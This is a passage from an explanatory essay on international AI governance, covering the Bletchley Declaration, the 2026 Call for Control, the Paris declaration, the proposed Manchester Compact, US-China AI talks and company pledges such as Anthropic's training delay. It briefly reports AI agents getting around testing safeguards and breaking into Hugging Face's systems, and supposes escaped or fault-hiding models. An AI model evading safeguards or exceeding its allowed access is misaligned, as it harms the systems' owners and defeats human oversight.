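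But those agreements came after the rivals had been able to destroy each other for years, and after a crisis in which they nearly did. They also left each side with enough weapons to deter an attack. The most ambitious treaty, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on an enormous scale. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. That November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents held three-way talks that touched on nuclear arms. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the talks might change history or become "a quickly forgotten photo op".

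The world survived the failure of the Baruch Plan, so governments had time to reach smaller agreements. They might not get that time if they fail to stop a race to superintelligence. But Baruch asked for nearly everything at once, and the agreements that lasted began with much less.

### What governments have said about AI

Governments have been fairly willing to say that AI could endanger everyone. At a summit in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Kenya, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It called many of AI's risks "inherently international in nature" and said the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed the signatories to research and more meetings but did not require anyone to change how they built AI.

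Agreement became harder after that. At a follow-up summit in France in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain refused. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to do for AI roughly what the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The United States voted against appointing its 40 members. The panel can report the evidence to governments but cannot make rules.

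#### The Call for Control

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, joined by others, issued a statement that went further. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before they release a model, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, support verification and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

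By 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the statement. One signatory was Kenya's president, William Ruto, so the Kenyan farmer's government has now asked for some control over a technology being built elsewhere. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes the statement as a call for binding safety measures. The statement itself is not binding, and even its third request is only to explore an institution.

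#### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, France then brought the matter to the UN Security Council, the only UN body that can impose legal obligations on every member. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Bengio making the argument about shared danger. He described a threat "that none of its members would choose, that none can contain alone".

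According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Dario Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. He and Sam Altman wanted to prevent one company or country from controlling AI's power. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the executives were right and that governments could not leave the problem to them.

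The United States and China, the two countries that mattered most, were less receptive. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global institutions. He offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country should be free to choose its own AI and criticised powers that sought "digital hegemony". He recommended models that anyone can download.

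The American and Chinese offers both promised wide access to AI, which also suits the two countries' companies. Poor countries might gain a lot from either offer, but neither would give Kenya a say in whether an American or Chinese company trained a superintelligence.

#### Paris and Manchester

The next declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), added companies as signatories. Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed it on 9 November. It includes loss of control among the risks to be managed and states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. The signatories agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. They also committed to safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent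 checks.

That last commitment is the closest to a duty, but how much a company has promised depends on how strict its government's standards are.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November. Under his "Manchester Compact", nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

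The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact there could reach the countries that stayed out of the earlier statements, but those countries could also weaken it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Business Quarter*.

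The table compares the four texts. The two more recent statements may have gained signatories since the dates given, because both remained open to new signatures.

| Text | On shared risk | On wide access | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | AI should be safe "for the good of all" | 28 countries, including the US, China, Britain, India and Kenya, and the EU | Russia |
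| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | Avoid "widening the gap between countries" | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the UAE and the European Commission | The US, China, Britain, France, India and Japan |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Risks are "inherently global" | AI should be "widely available to all" | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia; LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri | The US, China, Britain and Germany; Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese company |
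| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Humans must always keep control | Would cover beneficial uses | Nobody yet | |

The wording about danger has stayed fairly strong, but the two leading AI countries signed only the oldest and least demanding of these texts.

#### What the law requires

None of the texts in the table is a treaty, so the commitments governments made in them are not legally binding. Governments have imposed legal duties mostly through their own legislation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce the gravest risks and to report serious incidents.

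But a law about products is an awkward way to control a danger that may appear before there is a product. The Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it may not cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company could also keep its most powerful system for its own use and never sell it.

### The United States and China

The day before the Security Council meeting, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said that the people now warning about AI were the same people who had warned about global warming. He also said that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, but added that "we have to be careful". According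 to Roytburg, Trump had already written on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

Two days after the speech, Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, and they agreed to discuss AI's dangers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out what each government announced:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
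|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The accounts match except for the name. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement did not use the term. Trump uses it for AI in general because he decided that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the difference could mislead people. The two governments have not announced talks specifically about AI that far exceeds the best humans.

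The channel resembles the hotline of 1963, which limited no weapons but made it easier to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. It could be useful if an escaped American system began attacking Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A government also can't warn the other side about an incident before learning of it, and OpenAI took four days to learn that its own test was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

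Kratsios also set a limit on the talks, saying that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Xi sounded keener, telling Trump that the two countries compete in AI but "have even more reasons to cooperate", and that people should keep control of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that AI's value to them in global competition makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

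#### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of 2026. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It reports remarks by Trump on stable relations and Taiwan, but none on AI.

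The American side of the meeting is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails and that Trump described a strong shared interest in superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua does not mention guardrails. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it would be unwise to count the reported agreement as a commitment.

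The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before Trump and Xi met. The consultant George Chen expected progress to be easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and thought quick results on farm trade might build trust (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

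#### What Chinese officials fear

A Chinese leader who calls for human control of AI may be worried about political or social stability rather than human extinction. In a September 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the American talk of doom as "fearmongering" and worries more about people using AI to tear society apart.

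Other Chinese statements have been closer to the American warnings. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, has published a warning about human survival. Yi Zeng repeated his warning about human extinction at a forum in Beijing in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

But *Qiushi*'s website has also carried the opposite view. In June 2026 it published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, from the sister magazine 红旗文稿 ("Red Flag Manuscripts"). One contributor to the article calls AI a tool of production with no will, and attributes the panic about machines replacing people to ignorance of the technology. Articles in Party publications show which opinions are acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence of what Xi would give up to prevent a disaster.

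The difference between these fears affects what a government would agree to. A government worried mainly about its own hold on power might welcome limits on citizens' use of AI but see little reason to slow a state laboratory. It might still accept some of the same measures as a government worried about extinction, because a system outside all human control would also be outside the Party's control.

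### What the companies did after their warnings

Companies have warned about AI for years while continuing to develop it. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and that July he launched his own AI company, xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, and all three companies went on to train much stronger models.

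At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This is a real commitment to stop, but each company chooses its own limits and judges whether it has reached them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, called fears about AI overblown. According to ABC News, Altman slowed some of OpenAI's work that month and said that competitive pressure should never "justify recklessness".

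The most specific steps came on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay:

- Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.
- It would not release new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

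Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the delay. Smaller experiments would continue.

The 14-day wait addresses a danger that most other promises don't cover. A company can lose control of a model it has never released, and a model that helps to design its successor could pass on its faults. Two weeks gives researchers some time to look for those faults first, though perhaps not enough to find any that the model is hiding.

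The 42-day training delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than 42 days. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median postponement of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate depends on a model of how AI progresses, and other forecasters might reasonably get a week or no postponement at all. But the effect should be small when a single company stops one kind of work, because its competitors carry on and its own researchers continue with other things.

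A company that delays a model on its own might still use the extra time to make that model safer, and other companies may then find it easier to delay. But if the only aim is to give the world longer to prepare, the other leading companies need to delay too, which takes either an agreement between them or a law.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think these warnings are a form of advertising. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors and generals. Strict rules could also help the companies that ask for them, because a large firm can afford tests and lawyers that a new competitor can't. The Straits Times column calls "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase".

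Critics can point to some of Amodei's own arguments. ABC News notes that when he announced the slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. The export controls he supports also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A plan in which everyone slows down and the current leaders stay ahead would benefit leading companies such as Anthropic.

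The warnings have also created problems for the people and companies giving them. Roytburg reports that Trump singled out Amodei in a post about his government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Telling customers that a technology might kill them is an unusual way to sell it, and many businesses would prefer a supplier that said its products were safe. Some of the people giving the warnings have lost out personally. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks, according to ABC News.

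The companies did not invent the idea that AI could endanger humanity. Bostrom was writing about it in 2002, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Bengio, who also warns of the danger, runs a non-profit and does not sell a chatbot. The people who dismiss the danger have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI development doesn't slow down, and a president facing an election may prefer fast growth.

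A company's motives are poor evidence about whether its claim is true. Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that smoking caused cancer, and insurance companies have a financial reason to say that houses burn down. People settled both questions by studying the evidence on disease and fires. Motives matter more when we decide how much to rely on a company's proposals, such as those about what the rules should be and who should enforce them.

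We can't infer much about whether executives believe their own warnings about AI from the fact that they keep building it. An executive who is sure that a less careful competitor will go ahead anyway may sincerely think it safer to keep building. An executive who believed none of the warnings and wanted good publicity might behave in exactly the same way.

We can learn more from how companies respond to rules that would hurt their interests. A company that gives outside evaluators complete access risks embarrassment, and a six-week delay costs money even if it barely slows the field. But a company can reverse either step by itself. It would be much harder to support a law just for publicity if that law let inspectors stop a training run, including one that would keep the company ahead of its competitors.
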